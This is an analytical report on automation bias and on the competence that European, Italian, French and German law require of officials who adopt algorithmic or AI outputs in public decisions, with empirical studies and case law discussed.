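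Even people who know both the subject and the technology can be misled. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower than the other physicians. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the errors' effect, but it didn't prevent it.

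A general course may also teach the wrong thing, because officials need to know how their particular system goes wrong. Feedback on its past mistakes could teach them this, though the older evidence on feedback is mixed. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues reported that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing a system fail sometimes may keep people alert. But in a 2015 study cited by Green, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes wrongly avoided it afterwards. Showing staff only the system's mistakes may therefore teach them to reject good outputs. It would be better to show them both its successes and its failures, sorted by type of case.

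Some errors don't show up in a single file. Each rejection of a woman for a job or loan may look reasonable, and only a comparison of many decisions can reveal that the system rejects women too often. An official who never sees that comparison can't make up for it with expertise. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed the AI just as readily whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

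### Explanations, and deciding first

Explanations are sometimes more useful than Green suggests. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, if the explanation is that a payslip shows income above the limit, the official can look at the payslip. But if the explanation is that home region lowered a score by 0.2, the official has nothing in the file to check it against. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers verbatim quotations from the policy rules, and are testing whether this makes caseworkers more accurate.

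Explanations can also help with a specific fault, such as unfairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that participants made fairer parole decisions when they received explanations about fairness. However, the researchers simulated both the recommendations and the explanations, so they could make sure the explanations were right, whereas explanations of a real system may be wrong.

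Officials can also make their own decision before they see the software's output, which even Green considers promising. This should reduce anchoring, since they have already formed a view, but it might also make them stubborn. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, and both groups then rejected a lot of correct advice. No group saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether answering first was the reason. Deciding first also takes most of the time the software was supposed to save, so an authority would probably reserve it for a sample of files or for the most serious decisions.

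### When an official adds something

On a yes-or-no question, overriding a system improves decisions only if the official is right in more than half of the cases they change. Suppose the software gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, an official working alone would get 750 right, and the software's mistakes are unrelated to the official's. The two will disagree in 300 cases, and the software will be right in 225 of them. An official who overrides the software in all 300 makes 150 more errors than the software alone.

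Training helps less than one might hope. If it raises the official's accuracy from 75% to 85%, the official and the software will disagree in 220 cases, and the software will still be right in 135 of them.

Now suppose the original, untrained official has relevant information that the software lacks, such as a letter that arrived yesterday, in 40 of the 300 disagreements, and is right in 36 of them. If the official overrides only those 40 outputs, they correct 36 errors and introduce four, which leaves 932 correct decisions. The official is no better at the software's task than before, but can tell when they have information that it wasn't given.

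Experiments often give people no chance to get information the algorithm lacks. In a 2019 study that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, participants predicted better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians read the same cases as the model and had no patient to question for more information.

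People also tend to overestimate what they know. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants gave too little weight to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. Someone who behaves this way overrides the AI too often when they disagree with it, and checks too little in cases where they might have found an error.

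Child protection workers have more opportunity to improve on an algorithm's assessment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, of an algorithm that helped workers decide which reports to investigate. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, which is strong evidence that the algorithm helped the workers. The workers directed investigations towards children at greater risk but didn't follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This is weaker evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm, because the trial didn't let the algorithm decide alone.

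A worker may know things that are hard to extract from the file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through case notes but couldn't correctly pick out the notes that concerned a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may well be better at this, but they still won't have information that nobody wrote down.

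### When the system is better than the official

If the software is usually right, competence has to mean recognising when it is likely to be wrong, rather than doing the same job better. For example, a record may be out of date, the form may have no field for an important fact, or nobody may have tested the software on applicants of this kind. This skill is narrower than general expertise, and an official can learn it for a particular system. But it still requires knowing the work, since somebody who has never assessed an application is unlikely to notice what is missing from one.

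Officials may lose this knowledge if they rely on the software. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her point to current AI.

The best-known recent evidence on whether using AI erodes skill is a study of colonoscopies. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after were different, and that detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly. The study is a reason to watch for loss of skill but doesn't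 establish that it happened.

People may also never acquire the skill. According to *Brainrot* (2026), when Shen and Tamkin gave some of 52 novice programmers an AI assistant, those programmers understood the code less well than the others and were worse at finding errors in it, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters said they feared they couldn't do parts of their job without AI. Recruiters assess applicants, much as many officials do.

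For a public body, the more serious danger is probably that new staff never learn to make the judgments themselves. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had presumably learned to read mammograms without an AI's suggestions. If an office's new staff only confirm a system's outputs, the office may have nobody with comparable skill in 20 years.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, recommends bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. But *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping a worker involved when the system is better lowers the quality of the work now, in order to preserve a skill that will be needed if the system fails. In a benefits office, applicants would receive less accurate decisions. Officials could avoid this by practising on closed files, which would also let them compare their answers with the software's and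 with what later turned out to be true.

### What accuracy studies leave out

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this evidence and still want a person involved. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, notes that legal scholars also connect oversight with personal autonomy, fair procedure and liability. On this view, an applicant is entitled to deal with someone who can listen, give reasons and answer for the decision, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the software.

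The most practical part of this argument concerns unusual cases. Software could be wrong about every applicant in some rare situation and still do well in an accuracy study, because so few errors barely change the average. Green agrees that software can't adapt to new circumstances as a person can, and that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

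It isn't always clear whether an official who responds to the individual is making an error. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy influenced the judges but not law students. Posner and Saran treat sympathy as legally irrelevant, so by their standard the most experienced people did worst. Ignoring sympathy seems right for an appeal on a point of law, because the next defendant may be less likeable but have the same legal argument. But if a statute requires officials to decide whether a repayment would cause hardship, one who ignores the person's situation has misapplied the law.

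Green replies to the defenders that a human presence can also weaken accountability. Even an official who corrected every error would make it easier for an agency to defend an unjust system, and would take the blame for problems that only the agency's leaders could fix. A hearing is also worth little unless the official knows the law and the subject well enough to understand which facts matter, and has enough time and authority to act on them.

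An authority could also test this benefit by recording how often something an applicant said changed the decision. Polish job counsellors would probably have recorded few such changes, because their profiling interviews lasted only about five minutes.

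## What competence do European and Italian law require today?

No law now in force in Italy specifies what an official must know before adopting an output. The clearest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which will require public bodies to put high-risk systems under the oversight of people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but for most public uses it doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the requirements come from data protection law and from Italian statutes and rulings, most of which place the burden on the administration as a whole rather than on the official who signs.

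| Provision | Operative words | Who has to be competent | Applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | no decision "based solely on automated processing" | Nobody expressly, but a person must take part | Yes |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | "authority and competence to change the decision" | The individual reviewer | Yes, but not binding |
| AI Act, Article 4 | "take measures to support" AI literacy | The body must train its staff, to no fixed level | Yes |
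| AI Act, Article 14 | overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system | Nobody directly, because the duty concerns the system's design | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | "the necessary competence, training and authority" | The individual overseer | No |
| Public Contracts Code, Article 30 | a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" | Somebody in the process, without saying who | Yes |
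| Law 132/2025, Article 14 | the person "remains solely responsible" | A person must decide, and the body must train users | Yes |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such an effect. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law.

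A public authority can seldom rely on contract or consent. It usually acts under a statutory power rather than a contract, and somebody who needs a benefit to live on can't freely refuse consent. To automate a decision fully, it will therefore normally need a law that allows it and protects the people affected. In contract and consent cases, the GDPR guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires the law to include "suitable measures", and only a recital in the GDPR's preamble adds that these should include human intervention.

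The article never mentions competence. On its wording alone, a decision might fall outside it even if a clerk clicks "confirm" without reading anything. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in February 2018. They want oversight to be meaningful and not a token gesture, so the reviewer must be "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data.

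An official can have the authority to change a decision but lack the competence. The Dutch staff who reviewed flagged childcare claims could clear a family, but they had no way of knowing that the flag partly reflected nationality. The guidelines don't define competence. If it means being able to change a wrong decision for a good reason, it has to include access to the necessary information, which no training course could have given the Dutch staff.

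The guidelines also treat a decision as fully automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. This test is somewhat narrower than the one Green criticised, under which frequent agreement with the system is enough to make a decision fully automated. Officials who correct the few wrong outputs influence the result, so a regulator who looked only at the override rate would misapply the guidelines.

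### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined its method but kept the details secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

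The same reasoning could apply to a ministry that scores people and sends the scores to local offices. Under Poland's former profiling scheme, for example, local counsellors rarely changed the profiles that the ministry's formula produced. If such a scheme existed today, someone could argue that the profile itself was the decision, regardless of what the counsellor then signed.

This makes the official's competence part of the test for whether Article 22 applies. An official who receives only a score has little choice but to draw strongly on it, while one who has the file, knows what the score leaves out and has time to think can treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The Court set no threshold for "strongly", so an authority can't be sure how much independent examination is enough.

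It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same authority produces the score and makes the decision. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything. A single authority can't make either excuse as easily. But the 2018 guidelines would already cover an authority whose staff merely apply its own scores, so this uncertainty may not matter much in practice.

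In February 2025 the Court added a duty that is harder to meet without technical knowledge. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The Court held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Someone must therefore be able to explain the formula, though it need not be the person who made the decision.

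The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including a rewording of Article 22. These changes were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The changes to the AI Act passed separately and faster.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act distinguishes between *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it. A public body that buys a system is normally a deployer, and one that builds a system for its own staff is both.

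Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and mainly binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

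A system can comply with all of this even if the authority using it has no competent official. The provider may write an excellent manual that nobody at the authority reads. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, given the evidence that the bias persists in people who have been trained and told to check. A provider could design the screen so that officials record their own view before they see the output, but the article doesn't require this.

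Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It is the only binding provision in the table that expressly requires an individual to be competent. It doesn't define "necessary", but Article 14 suggests a standard, since the overseer presumably must be able to do what the system's design is meant to enable. For example, an overseer who misread the "95% accurate" fraud flag described earlier wouldn't be interpreting the output correctly.

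The provider's documents may not be enough to correct that mistake. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But the overseers also need the fraud rate among the authority's own claimants, which the provider may not know. To meet Article 26(2) properly, an authority would have to measure that rate itself and tell the overseers.

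The article also doesn't require the overseer to be the official who adopts the output. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources, so an authority could put three specialists in charge of oversight while hundreds of case officers sign decisions. This might satisfy the AI Act, provided the specialists can intervene in individual cases in practice. The specialists would understand the system better than a case officer could, but they wouldn't have read the applicant's file, so somebody would still need to tell them when an output conflicts with it.

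The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a street. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule would suit the London trials, where most of the people officers stopped had been misidentified. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in the police work where it is most needed.

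### Which public uses are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists most of the public uses that count as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential assistance and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim that assistance and those services. A machine-learning model that estimated how much care an applicant for the Prestazione Universale needs would fall under this heading.

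The annex also lists systems that decide on admission to schools and universities, select job applicants, or are used by authorities in asylum, visa and border cases. In policing, it covers tools that assess somebody's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which is what VioGén does, and many that assess the risk of reoffending, like RisCanvi in the Catalan prisons. Whether either tool counts as an AI system under the Act depends on how it works.

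The AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III omits some important ones. It doesn't mention the evaluation of tenders, so a model isn't high-risk merely because it decides which firm builds a bridge. The preamble excludes tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law enforcement category, so the Italian tax authority's VeRA, which selects taxpayers for closer examination, is probably outside the high-risk rules. For this kind of selection, the Italian data protection authority's requirement of qualified staff is stricter than the AI Act.

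There is also an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a preparatory task or improve something a person has already done. The exception never applies to systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate their circumstances or behaviour. A tool that sorts incoming letters by subject might therefore qualify, but a fraud score would not, even if the authority described it as mere preparation for the official's decision.

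The Commission issued draft guidelines on this classification at about the time the amendments to the Act appeared, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The guidelines should help with borderline cases such as the profiling of unemployed people, which might count as deciding on access to essential public services, depending on what "essential" means.

The AI Act doesn't apply to rule-based software, which isn't an AI system as the Act defines it. The program that assigned Italian teachers to schools would fall outside the Act, even though the Act lists employment as a high-risk area. The main source of law for such a program would still be the rules the Council of State developed in 2019 and 2020.

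### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union published an amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before that date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's guide to the amendments, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The guide attributes the delay to missing technical standards and a lack of designated bodies to assess systems.

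The guide lists 11 changes, none of which alters the content of Articles 14 and 26. An authority can therefore base its plans on the original requirements, but in December 2026 nobody can yet accuse it of breaching them.

The deadline may be even later for older systems. The 2024 text gave providers and deployers until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply, if those systems were already in service when the rules began to apply. The guide doesn't list a change to this date. An authority that installs a benefits model next spring might therefore use it for three years before it has to show that its overseers are competent, which gives it an incentive to buy early.

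Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems of any risk level. The Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but now they must take measures to support its development. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German learning platform that welcomed the outcome, explains that organisations don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

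The original article already required measures only to the organisation's "best extent", so the guide overstates the change when it describes it as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. But the words "sufficient level" gave people a reason to ask whether a particular official knew enough. Now an authority can probably answer by showing that it offered a suitable course.

An Italian office that began using a learned model to score benefit claims in December 2026 is fully subject to the GDPR, so an official who merely passes the scores on may not count as human involvement. The office must also support its staff's AI literacy, and Law 132 requires a person to make the decision. The office does not yet have to show that this person understands the model.

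### Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code

In 2023, Italy's legislature put the Council of State's principles into a statute on public contracts. Article 30 of the Contracts Code gives firms the right to know about automated decisions that concern them and to receive meaningful information about the logic behind them. It also prohibits discrimination and requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. The GDPR protects only human beings, so a company that loses a contract because of a faulty ranking can't rely on the GDPR's Article 22, but it can rely on Article 30.

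The word "capable" requires more than a person's presence. A member of the evaluation committee who can't tell a good bid from a bad one isn't capable of refuting a ranking, even if the software lets them change it. The article doesn't specify who makes the contribution or what they need to know. Galetta and D'Ancona's earlier suggestion of an internal "algorithm manager" is one way to fill this gap. The manager would understand the system, while others would understand the bids.

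Article 30 requires an authority that buys or develops a system to obtain the source code, the documentation and anything else needed to understand how the system works. Its tender documents must include clauses on the assistance and maintenance needed to correct errors and unwanted effects of automation. These duties address the problem of missing files that the union's experts had with the teachers' software.

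Each authority must also publish a list of the technological solutions it uses. To draw up the list, an agency that believes it uses "only computer systems" and no algorithms would first have to find out what it has bought.

In 2024 the legislature used much the same wording for inspections of businesses in Article 9 of Legislative Decree 103/2024, reproduced in *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli, 2025), a lawyer's collection of rulings and statutory texts. The article requires inspecting authorities, other than tax authorities, to automate their work progressively. Decisions on whether a business complies must involve a human contribution capable of refuting the automated result, and the business can express its view and contest the decision. The authorities must automate within their existing resources, so an inspectorate that lacks someone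 able to refute the automated result will have to find or train that person without extra money.

### Law 132 of 2025

Law 132 is more restrictive than Article 30 of the Code about what AI may do, but less demanding about the person who uses it. Article 30 lets a contracting authority use software to produce a decision if someone is capable of refuting it. Under Article 14 of Law 132, public bodies may use AI only to support their work, and must respect the decision-making power of the person who "remains solely responsible". The AI system therefore may not produce the decision, but Article 14 does not explicitly require the person to be able to refute what the system proposes.

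An authority would comply with the article's wording if it named an official for every decision, even if it never asked whether the official understood the system. A requirement to understand it could still be inferred from the word "responsible", since it makes little sense to hold someone solely responsible for a measure they can't assess. Galetta and D'Ancona treat the article as codifying non-exclusivity, and on that reading it includes the Council of State's demand for a capable person.

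Article 14 also requires authorities to make sure that interested parties know how the AI works, and to make its use traceable. For its use to be traceable, an official reviewing a complaint has to be able to find out what output the system gave, and probably what data it was based on. A decision that records only the official's signature wouldn't show this.

The third paragraph deals with knowledge directly. It requires each authority, as a body, to adopt technical, organisational and training measures to ensure responsible use and to develop users' "cross-cutting skills". That phrase suggests general skills, such as understanding what AI is and how people misjudge it. But an official who checks outputs mostly needs to know how one particular system goes wrong. An official could complete a good course on AI and still not know that the office's model has never been tested on self-employed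 claimants.

The law is stricter in healthcare. Article 7 leaves decisions on diagnosis and treatment to medical professionals and requires AI systems used in healthcare to be reliable and to be periodically verified and updated to minimise errors. Article 14 contains no such requirements for the rest of the administration, so officials with less expert training than medical professionals may also be using systems that nobody has checked.

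Parliament also gave the government twelve months from the law's entry into force in October 2025 to adopt decrees adapting Italian law to the AI Act. Those decrees can specify training and supervision in more detail. The duties in Article 14 don't depend on them, so an authority can't wait for a decree before choosing a responsible person or training its users.

The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) gives more practical instructions. In its three-year plan for 2024 to 2026, it tells authorities to provide for human oversight, data quality, transparency and a right to review when they use AI, and to concentrate resources on areas including risk analysis and staff training. Galetta and D'Ancona classify these instructions as soft law. In February 2025 AgID opened a consultation on draft guidelines for adopting AI in public administration. Both documents address administrations as organisations.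 A director can use them to decide what to budget for, but someone challenging a refusal would still have to base the case on a statute or a general principle.

### The farm-payment cases

Since 2020 the courts have applied the principles well beyond schools. One case concerned AGEA, the national agency that pays farm subsidies. For 2018 and 2019, a farmer in the province of Salerno had received an allowance that compensates farms in mountain areas for their extra costs. AGEA then ran the applications through a "new algorithm" for calculating reductions and penalties, and told the farmer it had overpaid.

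In judgment 7003/2022, the regional administrative court for Campania annulled AGEA's letters. Sforna recounts that the agency had referred only in general terms to the law in force, indications from the European Commission and a different method of calculation. It had not identified the rules that allowed it to reopen past payments, and it had not explained the new algorithm in terms that someone without technical skills could follow. The farmer therefore couldn't supply information that might have prevented the recalculation.

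The court also described the official's role in more detail than the Council of State had. The official must be able to step in at any time to talk to the person concerned, to check beforehand that the data are accurate, and to keep constant control of the procedure. This comes closer to requiring individual competence than anything in the 2019 rulings. Talking to the applicant is particularly useful, because an official who knows nothing about the code can still learn from a farmer that a field is in the wrong category.

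Sforna takes up Marchetti's argument that officials need adequate mathematical and computing skills to exercise such control. The facts of the case support a more limited conclusion, that whoever signed AGEA's letters needed to know which law allowed the recalculation and how the new method differed from the old one. A colleague who understood the software could have explained the difference in a paragraph. Sforna adds that administrations often don't know the logic of their own systems any better than the public does, and that the court didn't address this. If nobody at AGEA could have explained the difference, training the official who signed wouldn't have helped.

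Mattoscio (2023), commenting on the same judgment, repeats the view that a fully automated decision is unconstitutional in itself, but the result didn't depend on that view. The court annulled the letters because AGEA had not given reasons or let the farmer take part, and both failures would also have been defects in a letter written entirely by hand.

The other farm case concerned Argea Sardegna, the regional paying agency in Sardinia. The co-owners of some farmland wanted to sue a man who claimed to be their tenant, and asked the agency what subsidies he had received for the land since 2015. Argea replied that algorithms managed the payments entirely automatically in a central system. It said that extracting the figures would require paying the group of companies that ran the system.

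In *Cons. Stato, Sez. VI, 06/06/2025, n. 4929* (2025), the Council of State rejected this argument. An administration with primary responsibility for managing and paying the subsidies can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't know how its computer systems work. The agency has to extract the data even if doing so costs money, though the people who request the data can be required to reimburse the cost of reproduction.

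The co-owners in this case wanted information about somebody else's payments and were not challenging an automated decision, so the court's remarks on algorithms went further than the case required. The remarks still matter because the court cited Article 30 of the Contracts Code in a dispute unrelated to contracts and repeated its requirement of a human contribution. It also applied the principles to every kind of system, from simple algorithms to machine learning. This supports scholars who had argued that Article 30 expresses general rules.

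The ruling places the duty to know on the public body. Argea needed a contract that gave it access to its own data and someone who knew how to ask for them, not an official who could program the central system. Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, adds that a refusal on this ground could, absurdly, lead a less attentive observer to think that the agency had decided without having all the underlying information.

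### How other courts have used the principles

Other Council of State rulings in Benelli's collection mostly confirm its case law from 2019 and 2020. In judgment 5117/2023, the court accepts evaluation by a digital platform if people can review the results and know the platform's working assumptions. In judgment 2953/2024, it repeats that software may help with discretionary decisions as well as bound ones. Neither extract sets a standard for what the reviewer must know.

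Botti quotes another ruling that comes closer to one. In it, the Council of State held that the administration must verify that the tool worked correctly and that its results fit the aims and rules of the power in question. The administration met this requirement because it had checked that the software applied the statutory criteria. The court evidently considered such a check feasible, at least for criteria that the law had fixed in advance.

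According to Botti, the responsible official must examine the system's findings or proposed decision, correct or completely change it if necessary, and explain this in the reasons for the decision. But the official shouldn't reinvestigate the whole case, because then automation would only add work. This is sensible, but it requires the official to know which parts of an output need checking, since otherwise they can only redo the whole investigation or accept the output unchecked.

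Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, reads the case law as requiring a human official to always adopt the final measure, with the machine only assisting. Law 132 now requires this for AI. For rule-based software, Iorio's reading is stricter than the case law. The courts require someone who can check and refute the result, and they have never withdrawn their approval of software that leads directly to a decision.

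The older hostility to automation also survives in some judgments. In judgment 8808/2022, the TAR Lazio again contrasted human activity with the "impersonal" activity of a computer and insisted that automation must not sacrifice participation, access or reasons. A lawyer in Rome can therefore still find support for the view that an official has to investigate personally, although the higher court has rejected it.

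Several regional courts have ruled on software that fails or is too rigid. They have held that technical malfunctions in an online procedure mustn't harm the person taking part, as when a candidate in a remote examination loses the connection through no fault of their own. Botti quotes one court's complaint that software meant to speed up the application of the law had ended up replacing it. An applicant blocked by an INPS form could use that argument. Galetta and D'Ancona also report rulings in which courts expected participants to submit early enough to deal with last-minute problems. Either way, somebody in the office has to be able to tell a technical fault from an applicant's mistake.

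### Judgment 4857/2025 and tools that only support

The main limit on the principles comes from Council of State judgment 4857/2025, on access to the source code of proprietary software used in public procurement. The court distinguished algorithms that make decisions from those that merely support a decision "strictly" entrusted to people, and held that Article 30(2)(a) of the Contracts Code doesn't govern the supporting algorithms. Benelli's extracts include the court's reasoning but not the parties or the outcome.

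Article 30(2)(a) contains the duty to secure the source code and documentation. The extract, however, describes it as the rule on transparency, non-exclusivity and non-discrimination, which is in the article's third paragraph. So it isn't entirely clear whether support tools are exempt only from the source code duty or from all of Article 30.

The court also explained why an administration may not have the code. Under the Digital Administration Code, an administration should acquire ownership of software developed for it where possible, unless this would be too expensive. If it buys only a licence, the supplier keeps the code and can refuse to show it to others. The court thought that giving a claimant access then could destroy the software's commercial value without helping the claimant's defence. In 2020, however, it had held that companies accept transparency when they supply tools for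 the exercise of public power. The two positions are compatible only if a support tool doesn't take part in exercising that power.

That is true of some tools, such as a platform that receives bids and records when they arrived. It doesn't evaluate anything, and an official can check its work against a receipt. It is much less true of a program that scores the bids for a committee that has only an hour to consider them. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, distinguishes between supportive algorithms and those that are partly decisional because their output effectively determines the content of the act. He maintains that with both kinds the administration must name a responsible officer, give reasons and let people participate. The Campania court took the same position in the AGEA case.

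Judgment 4857 concerns what others can demand to see. Officials who use a support tool must still establish the facts and give reasons for their decisions, so the judgment doesn't excuse them from understanding the tool. But it may make those duties harder to fulfil, since an authority that needn't obtain a support tool's code has less reason to pay for it. If the committee later doubts a score, it may have only the supplier's explanation to check the score against.

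The judgment also gives public bodies a reason to call a program a "support tool", but after SCHUFA they can't rely on that label. Suppose a municipality buys a program that scores applicants for social housing, and its officials follow the ranking in nearly every case. The municipality would call the program a support tool because an official signs each allocation. An applicant could reply, using the reasoning in SCHUFA, that the score was the decision. To defend the label, the municipality would need officials who could explain why they followed a particular score. It would also help to have records of cases in which they didn't follow it.

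## How do France, Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States handle the same problem?

France and Germany mainly restrict which systems may make decisions without a human, while Canada and the United States tell public bodies to train the people who use the systems. The United Kingdom now lets authorities fully automate most decisions if the people affected can get a human review afterwards. In France and Germany, the GDPR and the AI Act apply in addition to the national rules.

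| Country | Main rule | Who has to know what | If the body breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | An algorithm may decide alone only if the administration can explain it in detail | The body in charge must understand the system | A court can annul the decision |
| Germany | Software may decide alone only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no discretion | No particular official | The decision is unlawful but usually not void |
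| Canada | Duties increase with the system's impact | Staff must be able to use and explain the system, and outside experts review it | The government can discipline the institution or its staff |
| United Kingdom | Safeguards apply if no person was meaningfully involved | Whoever reviews a contested decision | The regulator can act, and people can claim compensation |
| United States | High-impact AI needs minimum safeguards | Operators need training on the system | The agency must stop using it or obtain a waiver |

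### France: systems the administration can explain

In 2018 the French parliament expanded the cases in which public bodies may make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws are constitutional. They argued that administrations would stop assessing individual situations, and that with a self-learning algorithm, the administration wouldn't know which rules it had applied.

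The court upheld the law in its *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) because the software would only apply rules and criteria that the administration had set in advance. It also listed conditions. A decision based on an algorithm must say so, and the person concerned can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. The algorithm can't be the only basis for the decision if it uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, or if a protected secret prevents the administration from disclosing how it works. The person must also be able to appeal within the administration, which then has to decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

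The most demanding condition is that the body responsible for the processing must master the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it handled their case. The court concluded that a decision can't be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

This doesn't expressly ban every machine-learning system. The admissions model described earlier might learn from past decisions once and then stay fixed, so it wouldn't be revising its own rules. But the university still couldn't explain in detail why the model ranked Anna where it did, so it would probably fail to meet the underlying duty. The explanatory note in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, for the amendment that added the words "in detail" supports this reading. It gives deep learning as an example of what administrations should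 not use as the sole basis for a decision if they can't explain it.

French law therefore requires the administration to understand the system, but requires a person to judge the case only if somebody appeals. The official who hears the appeal needs to know the law and the subject well enough to decide independently. An applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake never appeals, although the administration must at least notify them that an algorithm was involved. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void.

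None of these conditions requires the administration to know how often the algorithm is wrong, so an authority that fully explains a bad formula could still comply. The conditions also apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so an authority might try to avoid them by having a clerk sign each decision. The SCHUFA ruling limits that option if the clerk simply follows the score. The 2018 decision reviewed the statute before it took effect, so it provides no evidence of how well administrations have complied.

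### Germany: decisions without discretion

Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automated means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning latitude in judging whether the facts meet a legal standard (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that the legislator, not the administration, therefore chooses which procedures are suitable.

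They find only a few real examples, such as vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee. The fee provision, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition that there must be no discretion. No official adopts a fee notice, so there is no official whose competence needs checking. Somebody still has to translate the rules into software correctly, but section 35a sets no requirements for what that person must know.

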